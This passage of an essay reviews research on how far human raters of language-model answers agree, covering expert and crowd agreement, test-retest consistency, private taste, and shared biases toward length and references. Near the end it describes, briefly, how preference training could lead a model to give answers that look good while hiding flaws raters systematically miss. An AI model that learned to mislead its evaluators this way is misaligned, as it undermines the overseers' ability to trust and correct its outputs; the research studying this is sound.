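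In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth et al., 2025), three communication scholars rated 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The scholars answered 21 questions drawn from four rating schemes, and their median weighted κ was 0.58. Crowdworkers' ratings, averaged where several people had rated a conversation, agreed with the experts' median rating at a κ of 0.33. The second figure measures agreement with the experts, and crowdworkers may have agreed more with each other.

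In one conversation, the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated one person's trouble as something everybody has. Of four crowdworkers, one thought it validated the person's feelings, one thought it encouraged them to say more, one thought it showed understanding, and one thought it dismissed their feelings. Overall, crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

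Even experts agreed little when the question was vague. The scholars had a κ of 0.77 on whether a reply offered practical advice, which a reader can point to in the text, but 0.29 on whether it communicated an understanding of someone's experiences.

For one of the schemes, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies they received. On six of the nine questions, the crowd's ratings were closer to the seekers' own (median κ 0.33) than the experts' were (0.11). Kumar and colleagues warn that the crowd and the seekers may both have been generous, which would make their ratings similar without any shared insight. They may well be right, but if the replies are meant to make people feel understood, the experts' agreement with each other isn't enough to justify an expert's objection to a reply that its recipient liked.

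### Physicians, professionals and researchers

Expert agreement varies widely in newer studies of language models. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, asks physicians whether a reply meets a written criterion, such as referring an emergency appropriately. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, and since nearly every case had exactly two judges, raw agreement was about 78%. But they marked 77% of the criteria as met, and two people answering at random at that rate would agree 65% of the time. κ is therefore about 0.37, equivalent to 68% agreement when both answers are equally common.

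HealthBench itself reports lower agreement between physicians, from 55% to 75%, probably because it uses a score that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. A Japanese version, *JHealthBench-L* (2026), reports 75.6% raw agreement between two physicians on 911 judgments. This is slightly below the raw rate for the English data, but κ is higher, at 0.51, because the physicians marked only about half the criteria as met.

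Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians did not agree more within their own specialties. We might expect them to if lack of knowledge were the main limit on agreement, but the test is weak because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases the physician had graded.

Missing information had a large effect on agreement among physicians. They disagreed on 28% of cases where the question was ambiguous or left out something they needed, compared with 13% of cases with no uncertainty. The rate was also 13% when the uncertainty was in medicine itself. Perhaps physicians agree about what is unknown in medicine because they know the same evidence, but their training can't supply details missing from a question, such as the patient's age.

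In *GDPval*, professionals judging work from their own occupations agreed with each other 71% of the time. That figure is less impressive than it looks because the calculation gives half credit when one expert declares a tie and the other has a preference. Two people choosing at random among a win, a loss and a tie would score 56%. An automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, only five points less than they agreed with each other.

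Researchers barely agree when they judge research ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), experts on language processing scored project proposals, some by other experts and some by a language model. To measure agreement, the study randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves. It used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked whether the other half's scores put them on the same side. They did so 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, even though this measure leaves out the middling ideas.

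The same measure gives 66% for reviewers at the AI conference NeurIPS in 2021, and 72% for papers on language models submitted to another conference, ICLR, in 2024. Conference reviewers see experiments and results, while the reviewers of ideas had to imagine them. That probably explains much of the difference, although the conferences also had different reviewers and a different range of submissions.

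None of these projects asked lay people to judge the same material, so we can't use them to measure how much agreement expertise added. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of lay agreement on a similar kind of task. In that study, 468 crowdworkers scored 900 chatbot replies on whether the replies supported the user's control over their own life. The α between one person's scores and the average of the others' was 0.32, and it would probably be lower between two individuals. Even 0.32 is somewhat lower than the physicians' agreement, but the crowdworkers also had a vaguer question.

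### Does an expert have to agree with other experts?

In 1974, the psychologist Hillel Einhorn argued that agreement with other experts is a necessary condition of expertise, and used pathologists' readings of biopsy slides as his example. The argument is strong when a question has one correct answer. If one pathologist finds severe disease on a slide and another finds mild disease on the same slide, at least one is wrong.

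David Weiss and James Shanteau, also psychologists, reply that experts may rightly disagree. A whole profession can share a mistake, and the first person to notice it will then disagree with everyone else. Weiss and Shanteau would look instead at a judge's own ratings. An expert should notice differences between items that other people miss, and should give the same item the same rating when it comes up again. Their index divides the first quality by the lack of the second:

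CWS = variance between ratings of different items / variance between repeated ratings of the same item

CWS stands for Cochran, Weiss and Shanteau. The statistician William Cochran's earlier work suggested the ratio. If a judge's ratings of different essays have a variance of 4 and repeated ratings of one essay have a variance of 0.5, the index is 4/0.5, or 8. A judge who gives every essay the same score gets no credit for consistency, because the numerator, the variance across essays, is zero.

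The index doesn't require a second expert, which is both its main attraction and its main weakness. A rater who scored essays by word count would do extremely well on it. A high score therefore rules out guessing and indifference, but it can't show that a judge is paying attention to the right thing. Agreement between raters can't show that either, but a second rater with different habits might disagree with the first and reveal the reliance on word count.

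Shanteau also compared agreement across professions, using correlations between experts' judgments reported in earlier studies. These were 0.95 for weather forecasters, 0.76 for auditors, 0.40 for clinical psychologists and 0.32 for stockbrokers. He connected high agreement with fast, clear feedback, among other features of the work. Forecasters who predict rain find out the next day whether they were right, but psychologists may never learn what became of a patient, and stockbrokers whose picks go up can't easily tell skill from a rising market.

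Feedback is a plausible reason that weather forecasters agree more, but there are others. Forecasters work from the same instruments and computer models, which would make them agree even if they never checked their forecasts against the weather. The cases they judged may also have differed more from one another, since a hurricane and a clear day are easier to tell apart than two similar companies.

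Livestock judges support Weiss and Shanteau's argument. In Shanteau's comparison, a judge's repeated ratings of the same animals correlated at 0.96, but two judges' ratings correlated at only 0.50. Carelessness can't explain much of that disagreement, because each judge's own ratings were so consistent. The judges had different standards, and we would need to know what the animals were for before calling either judge wrong.

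Reviewers of research ideas seldom see them carried out. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) describes a study in which researchers turned 43 proposals, some written by people and others by a language model, into finished projects, spending about 100 hours each. Experts' scores for the ideas mostly correlated only weakly with other experts' scores for the results. Before the work began, the language model's ideas averaged 5.4 out of 10 and the human ideas 4.6. Afterwards, they averaged 3.4 and 4.0, although chance could explain the second difference. Reviewers who never see such results have little opportunity to learn which features of a proposal predict success, so it isn't surprising that they disagree.

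### Knowledge, shared training or selection?

Experts might agree because they know more, because they learned the same standards, or because someone chose them for agreeing. Only the first reason makes their agreement good evidence of quality.

Specialist knowledge matters when responses have flaws that a lay rater would miss. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench*, paid specialists $250 an hour to check models' answers to questions about images, including college-level questions in 30 subjects. For those subjects and for mathematics, the specialists saw only responses that had reached the correct final answer. The researchers still discarded about 40% of the examples because the specialists found faults in the reasoning that a lay rater with an answer key would have missed.

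But the same project shows that experts agree more when they share a reading of the question. In pilot rounds, all three annotators agreed on whether an answer was correct only 61% of the time. Some had marked answers down over details that nobody could settle, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. Yasunaga and colleagues then told annotators to look for major errors and omissions, and explained what counted as major. Unanimity rose to 75%, which corresponds to agreement between two annotators rising from 74% to 83%. When annotators compared answers, they had no disagreement about which was better in 75% of cases, up from 63%. Practice may have helped too, but the annotators' knowledge of chemistry or accounting presumably didn't change between rounds.

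Shared training could also explain some of the agreement among the poets. Kaufman and colleagues recruited them through a website for alumni of a poetry workshop, so they may have learned some of their taste in the same place. In the empathy study, two of the three experts had trained together, but the median κ was between 0.54 and 0.60 for every pair, so training together can't have made much difference. All three still came from the same academic field, and its theories of good listening may have given them a common standard.

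Brief training doesn't seem to be enough to pass on such a standard. The crowdworkers for one of the empathy schemes had up to an hour of training with feedback. They agreed with the experts at a κ of 0.51 on whether a reply tried to explore the other person's feelings, a fairly concrete question, while the experts agreed with each other at 0.76. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, also reached 0.76 after Kumar and colleagues gave it a description of empathic communication and three examples scored by experts.

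Selection is harder to rule out as an explanation for expert agreement, because almost every expert has been selected in some way. Editors with their own tastes had chosen to publish the poets. But selection alone doesn't guarantee agreement, since the designers in TASTE agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance.

Screening can make lay raters agree on the wrong standard. The company that supplied the labelers to Ziegler and colleagues had a few trusted labelers judge many examples, and kept those on which several agreed. It then mixed these examples into the freelancers' work and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. If the trusted labelers preferred summaries that copied from the post, a freelancer who shared the researchers' standard would have been more likely to fail. That could help explain why the remaining labelers agreed with each other on 46% of the summaries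 and with the researchers on only 38%.

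## When raters disagree, is it error, taste or an unclear question?

Asking more people a question once can't separate slips from lasting differences in taste the way asking the same people twice can. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended requests. On some pairs the votes split almost evenly across the options, and we can't tell from the votes whether people were guessing or had firm, conflicting tastes.

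### What the second answer adds

Let q be the probability that a particular rater chooses the first response when shown a given pair. A rater with a firm preference has a q close to 0 or 1, and a rater who is guessing has a q of 0.5. The preference share p is the average of q over all possible raters.

A rater who judges the pair twice gives the same answer with probability q² + (1 − q)², or 1 − 2q + 2q². If E now means the average over raters, test–retest agreement on the pair is

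R = 1 − 2E[q] + 2E[q²].

Two different raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Since p = E[q], this is

A = 1 − 2E[q] + 2(E[q])².

Subtracting the second from the first gives

R − A = 2(E[q²] − (E[q])²) = 2 Var(q).

For a given pair of responses, let q be the probability that a rater chooses the first one. Test–retest agreement (R) minus agreement between people (A) is twice the variance of q across raters. If all raters have the same q, the gap is zero, however often they disagree. The gap is largest, at 50 percentage points, when half the raters always choose one response and half always choose the other. When R and A are averaged over a set of pairs, the gap between them is twice the average variance.

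Suppose raters repeat 68% of their own choices and agree with each other on 65% of pairs. The gap is 3 points, so the variance between raters in the probability of choosing a given response is only 0.015 on average. Two raters disagree on 35% of pairs, and a single rater is inconsistent on 32%, so about nine-tenths of the disagreement would remain if all the raters were copies of one person. For example, these figures could arise if 96% of raters leaned towards the same response on every pair, but each rater followed their own leaning only 80% of the time.

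Now suppose raters repeat 90% of their own choices but agree with each other on only 65%. The gap is 25 points and the variance is 0.125. Inconsistency explains 10 of the 35 points of disagreement, and lasting differences between raters explain the rest. For example, 81% of raters might lean one way and 19% the other, with each following their own leaning 95% of the time.

The derivation assumes that raters judge each pair afresh the second time. Raters who would repeat 68% of their choices this way will repeat 74% if they remember and copy their earlier choice on a fifth of the pairs. This widens the gap from 3 points to 9 without any change in taste.

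Asking raters to judge the same items twice catches slips but not mistakes they make every time, so differences that persist can still be error rather than taste. A rater who always clicks the left-hand response looks perfectly consistent unless the second round swaps the order. A rater who believes a false claim may, in both rounds, prefer the response that repeats it.

### Private taste in faces and paintings

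Several studies of beauty have measured taste by having people rate the same things more than once. In 2006, the psychologist Johannes Hönekopp introduced a method that splits ratings of faces into shared taste, private taste and error. Shared taste is what people's ratings have in common, private taste is a person's lasting departure from it, and error is what changes from one occasion to the next. He found that shared and private taste contributed about equally to judgments of facial attractiveness.

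Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied this method to abstract art. They had 95 women rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces on a seven-point scale, then again a week later. Among the women who judged by their own taste, private taste made up 74% of the lasting variation for paintings (leaving aside some women's habit of giving higher scores in general) but 36% for faces.

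*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* reports the same two kinds of consistency for judgments of other traits. The table shows the correlations from both studies:

| What people judged | Same person, two occasions | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| Gender of unfamiliar faces | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Attractiveness of faces | 0.80 | 0.48 to 0.58 |
| Dominance of faces | 0.62 | 0.37 |
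| Liking of abstract paintings | 0.71 | 0.19 to 0.21 |

According to *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people judging gender from faces agree with each other almost as well as their own consistency allows, so there is little room for private taste. With abstract paintings, people were nearly as consistent as they were with faces but agreed with each other much less. Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018) similarly found, in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts of human culture*, that people agreed more about faces and landscapes than about paintings and architecture, although their own judgments were about equally consistent in all four.

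These studies used ratings, but private taste also appears when people choose between two images. *Taxonomy of Individual Variations in Aesthetic Responses to Fractal Patterns* describes an experiment by Vessel and Rubin in which individuals had consistent preferences but agreed little with each other, especially about abstract images. Vessel and Rubin's explanation is that pictures of real things call up similar associations in most people, while an abstract image means something different to each viewer.

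We can use the earlier formula for bell-curve scores to convert the correlations for paintings into estimated rates of agreement on pairs. Two people would prefer the same painting from a random pair about 56% of the time, and one person would repeat their own choice about 75% of the time. So even where private taste is strong, inconsistency would account for more than half of the disagreement on pairs (25 of 44 percentage points), because many pairs contain two paintings that a person likes about equally.

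The balance between shared and private taste also depends on the items. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* points out that Hönekopp's estimates differed considerably with how varied the faces were. Leder and colleagues included both popular and unpopular pictures because a set of equally popular ones would have made private taste look more important. The same should be true of language-model answers, since if two answers are equally good by any shared standard, raters' choices between them can reflect only private taste and slips.

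Leder and colleagues also asked half of the women to rate the pictures as other people would. The private share fell from 74% to 68% for paintings and from 36% to 27% for faces. Telling raters to set their own taste aside may therefore help only a little, particularly when they have no clear idea of what others like.

### The case that raters disagree because of taste

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues argue that most disagreement about language-model answers comes from individual taste rather than error. They analyzed MultiPref, in which four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, in which three to five people scored the responses in each of about 12,000 pairs. They counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different responses and at least one rater's preference was more than slight. Raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

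The researchers then read samples of these pairs and listed the likely causes of disagreement. A pair could have several causes. Apart from disagreements about refusals, they found:

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
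| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Raters disagreed about complexity when a user had overheard the term "Schrodinger's cat" and wanted an explanation. One response mentioned the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, while the other referred to the theory's seemingly absurd consequences. They disagreed about aesthetic taste when comparing two recipes for refried beans in the style of the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky".

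These explanations are sensible, but Zhang and colleagues inferred them from the responses and did not ask the raters to judge the pairs again. Three of the researchers independently labeled the causes of 50 disagreements from each dataset and agreed only moderately (κ = 0.59 and 0.58). More importantly, two responses can differ in length without that causing the disagreement. To show that length matters, we would also need to know how often it differs in pairs where raters agreed.

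The number of diverging pairs isn't strong evidence of taste either. Suppose four raters have the same taste, but each independently chooses the wrong response 12% of the time. They will be unanimous on about 60% of pairs (0.88⁴) and split on the other 40%, almost exactly the rate in MultiPref. This calculation ignores ties and the strength of preferences, but it shows that small individual error rates can produce many diverging pairs, because one dissenter makes a pair count as diverging.

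Strong preferences on both sides are better evidence that raters really disagree. A careful rater who sees little difference between two responses is unlikely to mark a strong preference, though an accidental click could still produce one. Zhang and colleagues found that in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

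### The case that many preferences are unstable

Strong preferences don't always last, though. In the three-day retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* described earlier, people repeated 74% of their strong preferences and 59% of their slight ones, or 68% overall. The researchers had used a language model to select pairs of answers that differed substantially. After seeing these results, they tested their reward model only on choices marked "much better".

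A larger retest could change these figures a good deal. The 95% interval for the overall rate runs from about 57% to 79%, and would probably be wider if it accounted for the choices coming from just ten people. Chance could also explain the difference between strong and slight preferences. The rate isn't directly comparable to one from a forced choice, because a tie on the second occasion counted as a failure to repeat. Participants in the main study declared ties 18% of the time. Someone who declared ties that often and otherwise chose at random would repeat only 41% of choices, compared with 50% in a forced choice.

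We can't tell from the study how much of the disagreement between people is taste, because each participant judged answers to their own questions, which leaves no agreement rate between people to compare with the 68%. But 68% is low enough that we shouldn't assume every dissenting label reflects a different view.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research to argue that some labels don't express a preference at all. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times correlated only weakly. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion and to have answered just to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Later experiments found that people often form a preference while answering. They may choose A over B but give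 B the higher score, or decide differently when a 10% death rate is described as a 90% survival rate.

Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels into four categories. Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale and sometimes scored the same reply more than once:

| Category | What it means | Example of repeated scores | Cases | Suggested treatment |
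|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no real preference | 10, 50 and 100 for the same reply to "Hello" | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a preference on the spot | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model | 14 | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The task or the rater's reading of it has failed | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt | 4 | Fix the task or screen raters |
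| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude, though it may be unsettled | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 1 | Use it for training |

The three scores for "Hello" are a memorable example, but the 44 cases don't show how common non-attitudes are, because Ghafouri and colleagues included only repeated scores that differed by at least 15 points. The same person's scores differed by that much in 136 (20%) of 683 pairs of identical or very similar items. The median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, but many of these individual rates probably come from only a few pairs, since the overall rate is much lower.

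The categories also depend on the researchers' judgment of the content. They judged that greetings give people no basis for a preference, so they classified unstable scores for greetings as non-attitudes. But a rater might have a steady opinion of "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and still not know what number to give it. They might score it 100 one day because nothing is wrong with it, and 50 another day because it is nothing special. Asking raters to choose between two greetings would avoid this problem.

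Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons between clearly different responses reflect stable preferences. They also accept that variation can carry information, since a rater who picks A over B 75% of the time has a weak preference worth learning, even though that rater would repeat a choice only 62.5% of the time. They say the instability persists among raters who pass attention checks. This makes inattention, a simpler explanation for much of the instability, less likely to be the whole explanation, although people can pass a check and still lose concentration later.

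### When the question is unclear

Raters can be consistent and have similar tastes but disagree because they are answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater might take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each would probably give the same answers on a retest, which would make their disagreement look like a difference in taste. To find out whether the question is the problem, researchers have to change it or ask raters how they understood it.

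In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference between two responses. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. On a balanced choice between two responses, the increase for helpfulness would raise κ from 0.23 to 0.38.

One of their examples is the request "How to become a serial killer". One response answers it in an organized way, and the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. Two raters might agree that the first follows the instruction better and that the second is safer, but disagree about which is better overall because they weigh these qualities differently. Asking about each quality separately lets them record what they agree on.

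The new labels also matched the researchers' judgments more often. Researchers checked a tenth of the work and approved at least 90% of the separate judgments but less than 80% of the overall preferences. This suggests that the clearer questions improved accuracy as well as agreement among crowdworkers, though accuracy was measured against the researchers' own understanding of the criteria.

Splitting the question means that developers, rather than raters, decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety. Dai and colleagues, for example, train their model to be as helpful as possible while keeping expected harm below a limit that the developers choose. This is more transparent than leaving each crowdworker to make a private compromise, but agreement rises partly because raters are no longer asked about the trade-off.

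Changing the form of a question can also change the answer. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared direct choices between two responses with the preferences implied by separate scores from 1 to 7. The two methods gave different results for about 59% of 500 pairs. For one pair, people who compared the responses preferred the denser one, while people who scored them separately marked it down for being dense and not following the instructions.

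The 59% figure overstates the conflict, because in most of these cases one method produced a tie. The methods ranked the responses in opposite order in only 14% of pairs. If a tie in just one method counts as half an agreement, the methods agree 63% of the time. By the same rule, one person's direct choices agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time. So if different people gave the scores and the choices, ordinary disagreement between people could explain nearly all of the apparent conflict between the methods.

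Raters sometimes disagree because the prompt is unclear, as with a request to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. Zhang and colleagues attributed about a fifth of the disagreements they examined to unclear prompts. Rewriting the question for raters can't fix this, because a more detailed definition of "better" would only lead them to make the same guess about what the user meant. Developers could instead ask the user, or train the model to ask.

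### Should developers keep the disagreement?

In 2015, Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued that annotators often disagree for legitimate reasons, and they challenged the practice of keeping only the majority's label. In 2022, Barbara Plank introduced the term "human label variation" for differences that come from ambiguity or perspective rather than mistakes such as misclicks.

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that developers should preserve this variation for its own sake ("Selbstzweck" is German for an end in itself). In their view, a dataset that records only the majority's choice misrepresents the people whose values it is supposed to capture. They recommend recruiting raters who reflect the population a model will serve and releasing each person's labels. When a single decision is unavoidable, they suggest doing as courts do, which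 is to issue one binding ruling but also publish dissenting opinions.

Xu and colleagues also describe a case in which 100 people judged whether one sentence followed from another. The first sentence said that technological advances generally come in waves, and the second said that advances in electronics come in waves. Of these people, 82 said that the second followed from the first, 17 said that it might or might not be true, and one said that the first contradicted it. The 17 have a good argument, because something that is generally true of technology may not be true of electronics. The lone vote for a contradiction looks like a slip, but we can't be sure without asking that person why they chose it.

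The main difficulty with keeping all the variation is separating legitimate differences from errors. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that doing this reliably remains an unsolved problem, though annotators' written explanations help. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends fixing disagreement that comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, and keeping disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experiences. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly argue that researchers should check whether labels express preferences before deciding how to represent diverse preferences.

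Some evidence suggests that annotators have lasting habits. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four annotators who judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained their answers. From a single label and explanation, a program could identify the annotator 57% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. From the average of 50 such pairs, it succeeded 96% of the time. The annotators also used the labels at different rates. However, much of what the program recognized may have been writing style, which can differ between people with the same tastes.

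*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) also suggests that raters can disagree with one another while each stays fairly consistent. People rated how similar two language-model responses were on a five-point scale, and they agreed little about overall similarity (α = 0.373). When they later saw some of the pairs again in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the original. That is a lenient test, though a random rating would fall that close only about half the time. People were also rating similarity rather than quality, so the result doesn't show that their preferences are equally stable.

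Predicting which pairs people will disagree about is different from predicting which side each person will take, and the difference matters for training. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models strongly favored one response even when raters disagreed, and they built a model that was better at recognizing such pairs. This is useful because a developer may not want a model to learn a strong preference from a divided vote. But predictable disagreement isn't evidence that raters differ in taste, since raters who share the same taste and make random slips will also disagree more on close pairs.

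Knowing who gave each label helps a model only if raters have lasting differences. In both of the earlier examples with 65% agreement between people, the best prediction of an unknown rater's choice is right about 77% of the time. Knowing the rater's leanings raises this to 95% if raters repeat 90% of their own choices, but only to 80% if they repeat 68%, so a model tailored to each person would gain little in the second case.

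Developers could find out which case is closer to their own by showing raters some pairs twice. About 100 repeated judgments would usually be enough to distinguish 68% consistency from 90%. Confirming a gap as small as 68% versus 65% would take roughly 2,000 repeated judgments and as many comparisons between different raters.

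## Can raters agree and still be wrong?

Raters can agree with each other, and repeat their own choices on another day, while making the same mistakes. Suppose two raters each choose the better response in 70% of pairs. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 49% of pairs and both are wrong on 9%, so they agree on 58%. If they make the same mistakes, they agree on 100%, but each is still right on only 70%.

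More generally, if each rater is right with probability c, and both are wrong on a share b of the pairs, they agree on

A = 2c − 1 + 2b.

For raters of a given accuracy, every extra percentage point of shared error therefore raises agreement by two points. Solving for accuracy gives c = (1 + A)/2 − b, where b is the share of pairs on which both raters are wrong. If two raters agree 73% of the time, their accuracy is 86.5% minus b. If their mistakes are independent, b is 2.6% and they are right 84% of the time. If b is 16.5%, they are right only 70% of the time. The agreement rate alone doesn't determine b, so reliability puts an upper limit on validity but no useful lower limit.

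Shared error also limits what voting can fix. Suppose the worse response looks better in one pair out of five, perhaps because it states a mistake confidently. Raters are right 85% of the time on ordinary pairs and 10% of the time on these misleading ones, for an average of 70%. Even if they judge each pair independently, two raters agree 76% of the time. With nine raters per pair, the majority is right on about 80% of pairs. If nine raters were instead right 70% of the time on every pair, their majority would be right on about 90% of pairs, but any two of them would agree only 58% of the time. A developer who chose the group with the higher agreement rate would therefore get less accurate majority votes.

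### Length, references and polish

Raters may well share a bias toward longer answers, but this is hard to test because longer answers are often better. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 51 practicing lawyers to assess documents for 30 legal tasks, such as rewriting an indemnification clause in a client's favor. A language model wrote the documents, with instructions to make each one excellent, good or intermediate in depth, precision and four other respects. These three levels served as the answer key. When lawyers compared two documents, they chose the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time.

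The higher-level document was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so a lawyer who always picked the longer document would have scored almost perfectly. To separate the effect of level from that of length, the researchers kept the excellent documents and had the model write new lower-level ones that reversed the difference in length while keeping it about the same size. If an excellent document had 1,400 words and an intermediate one had 700, the new intermediate one would have about 2,100. Twelve of the lawyers repeated 300 of their earlier comparisons with the new documents. They chose the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

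If the change reversed the effect of length and affected nothing else, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent document about 57% of the time between documents of equal length. About two-thirds of their original advantage over chance would then be due to length. This estimate is rough, and the longer documents may have contained extra analysis that a lawyer could reasonably prefer. The quality levels are also only instructions to a model, so a lawyer who chose a lower-level document wasn't necessarily mistaken. But we couldn't have detected the problem by measuring agreement between the lawyers. In the original comparisons, a lawyer sided with the majority of the others 66.2% of the time, and they could have agreed that often whether they were all responding to quality or to length.

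The lawyers also scored documents with rubrics, which are lists of points to award or deduct. When several lawyers scored the same document, they agreed moderately well, with a reliability of 0.442. But the higher-level document got the higher score only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The two documents earned the same points on about three-quarters of the criteria, so lawyers who applied the rubric correctly often couldn't record a difference. The rubrics may have measured something useful that the three levels didn't vary, and some of the agreement may reflect differences between tasks. Still, a shared rubric can make people agree while they all overlook what it omits, and hiring more lawyers wouldn't fix that.

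References can have a similar effect to length. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people who evaluated language models' answers tended to reward dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. Identical scores could also hide different opinions. In one case, evaluators who gave an answer the same score variously considered it out of date, incomplete or off topic.

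Math problems have known answers, so raters' judgments can be checked against them. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 students whether a language model's answers to competition problems were correct. Half of the 40 answers were wrong. Each student saw some answers alone and others with the model's written justification. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification.

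That gap amounts to about four judgments, so chance could easily explain it, and the study is weak evidence that justifications do harm. It is more surprising that they didn't clearly help, because the students had already passed a test of finding errors in such solutions, and a justification gave them every step to check. The students had at most four minutes per problem and no scratch paper, so following the model's reasoning may have left them less time for their own.

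Training on preferences may make wrong answers more convincing. Zhu and colleagues followed a small model, Tulu 3.1, through its training on grade-school arithmetic, with other language models as judges. When the judges had accepted a wrong answer without seeing its justification, reading the justification led them to reject it 71.7% of the time before preference training, but only 60.2% afterwards. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes all responses more fluent and so removes signs of error from the wrong ones. People might not react as these judges did, but if they also mistake fluency for correctness, training on their choices would make later answers harder for them to judge.

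### Confidence follows the majority

Asking raters how sure they are may not expose a shared mistake. In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, Koriat (2008) gave 41 students 105 two-choice general-knowledge questions, deliberately including misleading questions. The students rated their confidence in each answer from 50% (a guess) to 100%.

A clear majority of students was right on 35 questions and wrong on 13. On the 35, students were more confident when they were right, with an average correlation of 0.47 between confidence and accuracy. On the 13, they were more confident when they were wrong, with a correlation of −0.24. They answered only 23% of those 13 questions correctly, but their confidence averaged 69%.

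People also gave the majority's answer faster and were more likely to repeat it when they saw the question again. A misleading question can therefore produce a wrong answer that people give quickly, confidently and repeatedly.

In *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, Koriat (2018) found the same relationship between confidence and accuracy across 16 experiments. Koriat argues that confidence is usually a good guide because people have learned from an environment in which their first impressions are mostly right. Misleading questions are exceptions that researchers have to search for.

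Preference training may also lead a model to exploit mistakes that raters share. It rewards whatever raters choose, and Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) warn in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that a model could learn to give answers that look good but have flaws evaluators systematically miss. If so, misleading answers would become more common during training, and raters who judged the model's early answers accurately could be less accurate on its later ones. Their agreement rate might not fall, because they would be making the same mistakes.

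Giving confident people more influence can make a shared mistake worse. Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, paired up people's answers and used the more confident answer from each pair. These answers were more accurate than those of the pair's better member when the majority was right, but less accurate when the majority was wrong. Developers who keep only strong preferences could have the same problem. Strong preferences are more repeatable, but some may be strong because a response misled the raters.

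### Finding what the majority missed

People's predictions of each other's answers can sometimes reveal that the majority is wrong. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, then selecting the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Suppose we ask whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65% of people say yes. Those people expect 90% of others to say yes, because they see no reason for anyone to disagree. The other 35% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they expect 70% to say yes because Philadelphia is more famous. The average prediction is 83% yes and 17% no. Since 35% say no, "no" is more popular than people predicted, and the method selects it.

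Prelec and colleagues show that this rule finds the best answer under assumptions where choosing the most popular or most confident answer can fail. They tested it on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and art prices. According to MIT, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. If the majority were wrong on 30% of questions, a reduction of that size would still leave the rule wrong on about 24%.

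The method works only if some people know that the majority is wrong. Princeton Engineering quotes Prelec's condition that there must be "enough information in the crowd to determine the correct answer". If no rater notices an error on page nine of a proof, none will predict that the others will miss it, and the method can't reveal the error.

A preference project could try the method by also asking raters which response other people will choose. A rater who has found a well-hidden mistake may expect most others to miss it. But when the choice is a matter of taste, a response may be unexpectedly popular only because people underestimated how common that taste is.

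### Why language models agree with each other more than people do

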